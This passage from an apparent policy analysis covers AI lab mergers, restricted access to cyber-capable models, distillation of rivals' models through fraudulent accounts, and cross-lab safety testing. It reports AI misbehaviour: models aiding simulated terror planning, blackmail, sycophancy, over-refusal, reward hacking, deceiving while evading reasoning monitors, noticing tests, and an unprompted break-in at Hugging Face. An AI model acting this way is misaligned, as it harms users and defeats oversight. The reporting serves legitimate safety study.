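| 0 | 1 | $2 billion |
| 1/4 | 1.33 | $2.7 billion |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | $3 billion |
| 1/2 | 2 | $4 billion |
| 3/4 | 4 | $8 billion |
| 1 or more | The number never falls | No limit |

The leader breaks even if three purchases attract one new laboratory, and loses money if they attract more. The table leaves out the danger each new laboratory poses before the leader buys it, so if safety is the aim, the limit is lower than one new laboratory per three purchases.

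A leader that buys rivals for safety may also reward recklessness. If it pays half of the loss each rival would cause it, a careful laboratory that would cause a $1 billion loss gets $0.5 billion, which doesn't cover the cost of starting, while a reckless one that would cause a $6 billion loss gets $3 billion. Founders hoping to sell would then do best by looking fast and careless.

The leader could try to discourage new rivals by announcing that it will never buy a laboratory founded after a certain date. Investors might not believe it, because once a dangerous laboratory exists, the leader would still rather buy it than face the danger. The leader would do better to keep the prices it pays low. Inflection's investors reportedly got back only a little more than they had put in, which gives investors little reason to fund a similar company. Google's payment for Character.AI, by contrast,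 reportedly valued the company at about two and a half times its valuation a year earlier.

How much this matters in AI is hard to measure. Kazimirov cites research finding that fewer than one in ten successful American start-ups now reach the stock market, so investors already expect most of the others to be sold to larger firms. But investors in a $25 billion company probably hope for much more than a buyout. The prize itself may attract so many new developers that the prospect of a buyout adds few more. Either way, the leader has to buy laboratories faster than new ones appear.

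### What merger review looks for

A merger between leading laboratories would also have to get past competition authorities. In the United States, companies must notify the government of purchases above a certain size. The authorities can then ask a court to block a merger that may substantially reduce competition in a particular market.

Kazimirov explains why merger review works badly for young AI companies. Some deals are too small to trigger the notification rules, so nobody reviews them beforehand. When the authorities do review a deal, they must define a market, but it is unclear which market a general-purpose AI model belongs to, or whether it competes with a search engine. A start-up may also have no finished product and almost no sales, so its importance lies in what it might invent, which a court can't easily measure.

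Quasi-mergers are also harder to block, because a court can stop one company from buying another but can't order engineers to stay in their jobs. This is one reason Nvidia might prefer to hire Reflection's staff, which could spare it a lengthy review. Such deals can still draw scrutiny. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

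Kazimirov wants authorities to distinguish deals that combine useful skills from *cooptive acquisitions*, which stop a young company from becoming a serious competitor. At the extreme is the *killer acquisition*, in which the buyer eliminates a future competitor without producing benefits that make up for it. Since buyers rarely admit to this, he suggests looking at circumstantial evidence:

- whether the licence stops the start-up from serving anyone else;
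- whether the buyer paid its investors unusually well;
- how closely its product competed with the buyer's;
- whether the buyer discontinued the product.

He considers what the buyer does with the engineers and technology afterwards the best evidence of all.

A company that bought a reckless rival to shut down its research would fail almost every one of these tests. It would probably pay a high price for a close competitor and then end its main project. Kazimirov worries that such purchases slow innovation, and a safety-minded buyer would be trying to slow one kind of innovation. The buyer could argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth more than the lost competition, but it would have to persuade a court that the danger was real and that it could judge safety better than the company it had bought. If it said nothing about safety and kept the engineers at work on its own products, it would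 be more likely to win approval, but the deal would do less to reduce the danger.

A large company can also influence a rival start-up without buying it, by investing in return for board seats, advance notice of new products or exclusive agreements. Kazimirov calls this *staking*. Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI each came with an arrangement for the start-up to use the investor's computers. Such investments could also carry safety conditions, but they have mostly financed larger models.

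### One organisation or several

Combining the leading laboratories might be a mistake even if the owners agreed, the authorities approved and the staff stayed. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the most extreme case, in which all AGI development in the West becomes a single project, probably with close government involvement. It tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

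When several projects are developing AI, each has competitors with the expertise to recognise misconduct and a reason to expose it. A single project would have no such competitors, so few outsiders could tell whether its leaders had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them. It would also face less pressure to sell its best systems, and could keep them for itself while everyone else used weaker ones. Forethought fears that this would make it easier for a small group to seize power permanently. The project's founders could write rules to prevent this, but rules would be a weaker check than competitors, because the leaders might ignore them once they were powerful enough.

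The same argument applies to honest mistakes. Suppose a laboratory misses a dangerous flaw in 20% of its new systems, and its competitors would catch half of those flaws. Only 10% of its systems would then have a dangerous flaw that nobody caught. If a merger removes those competitors, the merged laboratory must miss dangerous flaws in fewer than 10% of its systems for the merger to improve safety.

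A laboratory that bought its rivals might manage this, because it would have more time. In Gan's model, two laboratories race more slowly than three and are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Each separate project also gives someone another chance to build a misaligned AI. Outside criticism helps only if a laboratory hears it in time and acts on it, and a laboratory afraid of being overtaken may do neither.

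Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing within the West but doubts that it would do so by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and governments could restrain several companies by regulation. Competition can even encourage safety, because companies want to look more responsible than their rivals and customers may prefer a safer product. This is plausible for faults that customers can see, but less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, since customers could not tell it from a safe one before buying.

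The case for merging laboratories therefore depends largely on how likely misalignment is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from it below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher figure, or a failure to regulate the companies, could change their conclusion. Gan's estimate of 75% for a race between three laboratories would be a much stronger reason to merge them and worry about their power later. If alignment were nearly solved, there would be almost no reason to merge them, because the main remaining danger would be what the owners chose to do.

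Combining five laboratories into two or three would reduce the number of racers while leaving at least one competitor able to check the others' work. Merging the last two would end the race but also remove the last independent expert critic. Outside auditors could replace some of that criticism if they had full access to the systems and could delay a release, but they would probably still know less than a rival building similar systems.

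Merging Western AI developers into one project would still leave China free to compete. Forethought thinks that combining Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause, but that China would probably respond by centralising its own work and trying harder to steal the West's models. Bureaucracy might also slow the Western project and shorten the lead. Forethought's best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

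## Giving rivals access to a stronger system

A leader that cannot buy another developer may still be able to rent its system to that developer. The *substitution argument* for doing so is that a company with access to a better AI than it could build will save its money and stop building. The anonymous participant in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat made a similar argument.

Nobody has tried this with an AI known to be aligned. The closest cases are two programmes from 2026 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations models that they considered too dangerous to release fully. Both companies wanted to improve cyber defence, not to persuade rivals to stop, so the programmes are only indirect evidence about the substitution argument. They do show who gets access when a leader has something scarce, and what the leader asks for in return.

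### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, Anthropic trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April, the company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available and would instead let 11 partners use it: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

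Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all train their own AI models, though only Google was clearly competing with Anthropic to build the most capable one. The named partners did not include OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Members could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws or simulating attacks on their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Members were also supposed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. None of the published terms limited what a member could build or train, whereas governments that have offered nuclear technology in exchange for restraint have asked for much more.

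Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined.

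Many others wanted to join, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted roughly 200, at most 0.2% of that number. This demand suggests that a leader could ask for a lot in return for access, but Anthropic does not appear to have asked any AI developer to slow down.

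Glasswing excluded the rivals that Anthropic was most worried about. Chinese developers could not join, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's abilities as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

### Protection that needs nobody's consent

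Glasswing may still have reduced the danger from those rivals, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, no matter whose AI they use. Karnofsky wanted Magma to use its safe system this way.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers have since fixed these flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's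 previous best model.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained only by volunteers. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

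These were early figures, and Anthropic expected many more repairs within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. But a hold-out's AI could find the same flaws in the meantime. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The programme gave defenders a head start, but how much it helps depends on how quickly people install repairs.

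### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully controlled, with a general model for ordinary work and less restricted versions for approved users. In August, OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explained that the company wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers used AI on a large scale. OpenAI also let security companies build its models into their own products, so that customers could benefit without applying to OpenAI.

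Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because testing had revealed the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers could use its full abilities. Anthropic does much the same. Its Claude Fable models are the public versions of its Mythos models, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

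OpenAI reached this point about four months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, so one company's restraint in releasing a model did not stop another from building a similarly worrying one. OpenAI was not a named Glasswing partner, but access to Mythos Preview would probably have made little difference, because tools for defenders can't replace a company's main product.

The restrictions also limit who can use a model without controlling how it behaves. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, without anyone telling them to. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, according to OpenAI's account as reported by the technology site Fame Systems. But a rival that replaced its own AI with a system like this would only be exchanging one possibly misaligned AI for another. Substitution makes the world safer only if the leader's system is safer than the rival's.

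### Whether customers stop building

Ordinary commercial access is a better test, because several large AI developers have used or sold competitors' models for years. Anthropic lets customers use Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also train their own models.

Microsoft relied mostly on OpenAI's models, then began training large models of its own after it hired Suleyman. Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024, more than a year after it first invested in Anthropic. Google clearly kept competing after it joined Glasswing in April 2026. It has continued to release new Gemini models, though the first of these are weak evidence, since Google must have been working on them before it joined. But in a comparison that Anthropic published months later with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Anthropic's newest public model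 on a test of business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

Apple comes closest to supporting the substitution argument. In January 2026, it agreed to base its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini, after long delays to an improved version of its assistant, Siri. But Apple had never been close to building the most capable AI, and it did not promise to stop developing models. No public evidence suggests that any of the four gave up a serious attempt to build the most capable AI because it could use somebody else's system.

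Rivals with access to a stronger system still have good commercial reasons to develop their own. A company that can fall back on its own model can negotiate a better price for access, and it keeps the whole profit when customers choose that model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn money when customers run a competitor's model on their computers, so they can offer that model and still develop their own. A rented model that writes good code can even help a rival's engineers train another model.

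Access to a stronger model probably replaces in-house development more readily at companies that could barely afford to compete. Character.AI came to rely more on other companies' models, and Manus built its agents largely on them from the start. Many other firms may never have considered training a model because they could rent one, but those decisions leave no record. Cheap access may therefore keep the number of developers down without removing any of the leading ones. Access has also become cheaper. By November 2026, Anthropic charged about a third as much for Mythos 5.2 as it had first announced for Mythos Preview.

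### Distillation: using access to build

A developer can also use a rival's system for *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same from outside by sending the stronger model a very large number of prompts and collecting its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It can also have the stronger model grade the answers of the model being trained, then use the grades as a training signal.

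Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to the report, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They gained access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

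The numbers grew over the summer. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. It also attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba, according to 93.5 The Lloyd.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges from May to July 2026 |
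|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | no total reported |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total reported |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of carrying out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, a campaign that Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes. If Anthropic counted both totals in the same way, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. The average would then have risen from about 0.6 million exchanges a day to at least 2.2 million. Part of that increase may be due to Anthropic getting better at recognising Alibaba's accounts.

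All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The companies did not respond when CNBC asked for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. But OpenAI has made a similar complaint, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, as Just Security reported.

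It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Anthropic says that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish this, because a thousand difficult problems may improve a model more than a million ordinary conversations. Chinese developers certainly have a large disadvantage to overcome. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

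One of Moonshot's alleged methods shows that substitution and distillation can happen at the same time. Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, presented the answers as its own, and then trained its model on the exchanges. Moonshot was using the better system in place of its own, as the substitution argument predicts, but this use also helped it build a replacement.

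These developers had no permission to use Claude, so we cannot infer from their behaviour what they would have done if honestly offered access. Perhaps a developer with a secure contract would copy less. But a ban did not keep these developers out, and a legitimate customer could distil with less effort unless the leader watched it closely. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, thinks distillation is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

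Giving rivals access to a stronger system can shrink the lead that its developer wants to use for safety work, because rivals can train their own models on the system's outputs, a method called distillation. In Armstrong's race model, if access lets a close runner-up narrow the gap by a third, the leader's safety falls unless access also reduces the runner-up's enmity by at least a third. The copied model may also be less safe than the original. Anthropic expects models distilled from its own to lose most of the original safeguards. This is plausible because the distillation campaigns it described mostly collected examples of reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, not examples of when to refuse.

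### How long a leader has something to offer

Access is worth paying for only while the leader's system is much better than what a rival can get elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, estimated on 29 May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, similar to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and slightly wider than at the previous measurement in October 2025.

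The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same correction to Epoch's estimate would put open models seven or eight months behind. A general index may also miss differences in particular skills. Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that a model Moonshot released ten weeks later rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key tests, but it may not have matched them at hacking.

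On any of these estimates, a leader has less than a year, and perhaps much less, to trade access for restraint. A rival that dislikes the terms can wait and download a comparable system. Many customers won't need to wait, because older or smaller models are good enough for routine work and can cost up to 50 times less. A company that chooses an open model may never build its own, but it then relies on a system that nobody can monitor or withdraw and that any reckless developer can build on.

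### Interfaces, withdrawal and weights

When a rival uses a system through an interface, the leader can block dangerous requests and look for signs of distillation, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. By default, Anthropic keeps records of customers' use of its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. Few developers would want a competitor to hold records of their unreleased research, and an army would want it even less. According to Anthropic, one of the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude came from someone probably connected to the Chinese military and was about a person tracked by surveillance cameras. A rival that values secrecy therefore has a reason to keep building its own system even if the leader's is better and free.

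An interface also lets the leader cut the rival off, and sometimes a government makes that decision. In 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval. Patell and Guest worried that a leader might break its promises once it became powerful enough, but Anthropic does not seem to have wanted to withdraw access. A foreign developer would therefore have to trust both the company and its government.

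A made-up example shows how the risk of withdrawal affects the decision to build. Suppose that a company could gain $4 billion by building its own system. Renting the leader's would gain it $8 billion if access lasts and nothing if it ends. The company could also rent while paying $1 billion for a small team that keeps its own research going. If access ends, that research will be worth $3 billion. If the probability of losing access is *q*, the expected gains in billions of dollars are

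- 4 from building;
- 8(1 − *q*) from renting alone;
- 8(1 − *q*) + 3*q* − 1 = 7 − 5*q* from renting and keeping the team.

The company gives up its own research only if *q* is below one-third. Between one-third and three-fifths, it rents but keeps the team, and above three-fifths it builds. If the rented AI does some of the team's work and halves the team's cost, the middle range widens to between one-sixth and seven-tenths. Better access can therefore make a rival more likely to maintain its own programme, because keeping it as insurance costs less.

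The leader can gain some influence by threatening to withdraw access. It could promise access for as long as the rival allows inspections or trains no model above a certain size. But the more often the leader or its government uses this power for other purposes, the less a rival gains by complying. A contract with long notice periods, or with an outside body deciding when access may end, would make the offer more attractive but leave the leader less able to respond quickly to misuse.

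Handing over the weights would remove these worries. The rival could run the system in private for as long as it liked, so it would have less need to build anything equally capable. But it could also remove the safeguards and use the model as the starting point for a stronger one, and the leader could no longer withdraw access. Sharing the weights is therefore the form of access most likely to satisfy a suspicious rival, but also the one that helps it most if it decides to continue development. A leader might still consider sharing them with a rival that is about to build a comparable system anyway, because the rival would gain little new capability and might abandon a more dangerous design.

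## Sharing safety methods between competing labs

A developer can share its safety methods without sharing its model. OpenAI and Anthropic made the best-documented attempt at this in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They shared methods for finding faults, which are easier to hand over than methods for preventing faults through training.

### What the two companies found

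Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, all of which were already public, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so the other's tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor invented scenarios, played the user and held conversations of up to 80 turns with each model being tested. Another Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or shop for nuclear materials, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Claude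 Opus 4 sometimes did the same but resisted more.

OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models in most of these tests, and was the only model without a sycophancy problem (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). But it refused harmless requests in about 4% of the auditor's extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate test that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

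OpenAI (2025) found different weaknesses in Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were excellent at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and matched o3's perfect score at protecting a hidden password. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Rewording a harmful request as a question about the past often worked. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also invented more facts.

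OpenAI also put the models through 13 scenarios that tempted them to lie, cheat or sabotage a task, running each scenario 100 times. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. The scenarios may have favored Claude, because OpenAI had developed nearly all of them by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic's tests may also have favored Claude, because Anthropic ran OpenAI's models through software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations.

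Later improvements are hard to trace to the exercise. Anthropic reported its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was much better at resisting misuse and somewhat less sycophantic. OpenAI reported progress on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse in GPT-5. But both companies released these models in early August, only about a month after the tests ended, and neither credited the other's findings. OpenAI said Anthropic's results generally matched what it was already working on. Both companies found the exercise useful for improving or re-examining their own tests.

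### Attempts to repeat the exercise

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped cross-testing would become a "regular practice", and both companies hoped Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would take it up, according to iAfrica. But Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests could reach more developers. Trust was also limited. That summer, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking a ban on using Claude to build competing products.

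The companies nearly agreed to a second exchange, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement that would let each company test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. That condition would presumably make distillation harder.

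Reports conflict on what happened to the deal. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies reached the contract stage, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary, but his version better fits the original headline and introduction in The Information, which placed the idea in "the recent past", before the summer's security incidents. No results from a second round seem to have appeared.

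An OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Altman also backed an industry-wide standards body.

For its most sensitive testing, however, OpenAI chose organisations that do not compete with it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Anthropic had no such access in 2025. An independent evaluator can also share lessons between rivals without revealing either one's secrets to the other. Apollo had already helped OpenAI design its 13 scenarios, and Bowman and colleagues thanked Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn for helping to arrange the exercise.

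### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created a more permanent channel in 2023 by founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous new capabilities. If a rival's model has a weakness, this could help a company fix the same weakness in its own model before attackers find it there.

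Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the arrangement is voluntary and that very few details about it are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members share anything, or whether a warning from one company has ever led another to delay or change a model. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing an unfixed flaw publicly would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings members shared and how many were acted on, without describing any flaw.

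Felstead thinks companies could go further by working together directly than through the Forum. They could make binding commitments, exchange staff expertise, or lend computing power to smaller developers for safety work. He also thinks fear of antitrust law may deter them, even where that fear is unfounded.

### Why some methods spread

The most successful shared safety method is probably *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses those predictions to train the first model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, published an early version together in 2017. They wanted to teach an AI goals that are hard to write down, and demonstrated the method by training a simulated robot to do a backflip.

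Other developers adopted the method because it made their products better. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training initially made the model worse at some standard tests, a drop known as an alignment tax, but OpenAI reduced it by mixing in some of the original training data. Anthropic found that the training harmed small models' performance on many standard tests but slightly improved that of large ones. For a company selling a chatbot, the benefits effectively outweighed any such drop, so it had a reason to adopt the method whatever it thought about safety.

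Safeguard classifiers are harder to sell. These are separate systems that check what a user asks and what the model writes, and stop the conversation if it becomes dangerous. Customers with harmless requests gain nothing from them and may have to put up with mistaken refusals. Anthropic has published the cost of two versions of its *constitutional classifiers*, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about what to allow:

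| | Extra computing power | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| First version, early 2025 | 23.7% | refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Improved version, January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% refused |

The first version reduced the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The improved version uses less compute mainly because it screens every conversation with a simple check of the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier.

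A made-up example shows how much this saving could matter. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and spends $400 million a year running its models. Without classifiers, it faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would bankrupt it and cost the world $1 trillion. Removing that risk is worth $1 billion a year to the world but only $50 million to the company, which can't lose more than it is worth. If the company cared only about its own losses, it would refuse the first version of the classifiers, which would cost it $95 million a year, but accept the improved version, which would cost $4 million.

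Even the cheaper version would not persuade a company that thinks the danger is much smaller. If its leaders put the chance at 1 in 20,000, they would expect to save only $2.5 million by spending $4 million. Lowering the tax is therefore more effective at winning over developers who do not care about other people's losses than developers who do not believe in the danger.

AI itself may lower the alignment tax further. In August 2026, automated AI researchers reportedly mitigated ten different alignment failures. The owner of an aligned AI might therefore be able to use it to find cheaper methods and adapt them to other companies' models, which would help developers without large safety teams. However, a method that AI finds cheaply may still be expensive to run. Neither people nor AIs can work on a failure until somebody notices it, so an AI that successfully hides its aims would be the hardest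 to correct.

### Public methods, uneven results

If publishing safety methods were enough, developers would be about equally careful by now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that they are far from it. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. These are some of the grades:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
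|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and its index partly rewards companies for publishing what they do, so a secretive company could be somewhat safer than its grade suggests. Still, the top four companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and none of the other five is on Felstead's list of members. Membership probably did not cause the whole difference, since careful companies are more likely to join. But this split means the Forum's private warnings go mostly to developers who already do the most safety work.

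Many AI developers have adopted safety frameworks, but some have since backed away from the costly part, the promise to pause. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, a first company tried it that September, and by 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Publishing a framework costs little compared with stopping a profitable project. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did.

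Tests of particular faults also show wide gaps, even among rich companies. The startup Gray Swan measured *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model reads. Such attacks succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, while the worst model, made by Nvidia, failed 94.3% of the time.

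Google and OpenAI could therefore both gain from an exchange. But companies may be least willing to give away these methods, because customers will pay for an AI that finishes its work honestly and can't easily be hijacked. Much testing also remains inside the companies, as Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), so a developer may not know which of its rivals has solved its problem.

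### Methods that do not transfer

A lab that wants to adopt a rival's safety method may find that it does not work on its own system. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without revealing the answer, however the student asked. GPT-4.1 did much better when OpenAI put the rule in a "developer message", a separate level of instruction that ranks above the user's. Claude had no such level, so Anthropic could not have copied the fix directly. Anthropic had to leave out some of its own tests because it could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which those tests required.

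Monitoring a model's written reasoning is another method that may not transfer well. In the 2025 scenarios, o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, but Claude Opus 4 often avoided words that suggested deception even while it deceived. A monitor that works well on o3 could miss the same behaviour in Claude. Newer models may write out even less of their reasoning. Mint describes *recurrent depth*, a technique in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. This can make the model more capable but harder to monitor.

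The same difficulty applies to the classifiers that use less compute. The check that saves compute relies on patterns inside a particular model, so another developer would have to train its own version. The classifier would also be of little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone running the model could leave the classifier out.

A related problem is that a training method does not determine what values a developer uses it to teach. Anthropic has its models judge their own answers against written principles, while OpenAI trains its models to reason about written safety rules before answering. Anthropic describes research that tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. The models often responded very differently, and some of the differences were between models from the same company.

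Tests are easier to share than training methods, but sharing can make them less useful. Both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes detected that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour less reassuring. Developers may also train their models to pass a published test without fixing the underlying fault. A useful exchange would therefore need a steady supply of new tests, with each company keeping some of its tests secret from the others until it runs them.

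### Methods that also make AI more capable

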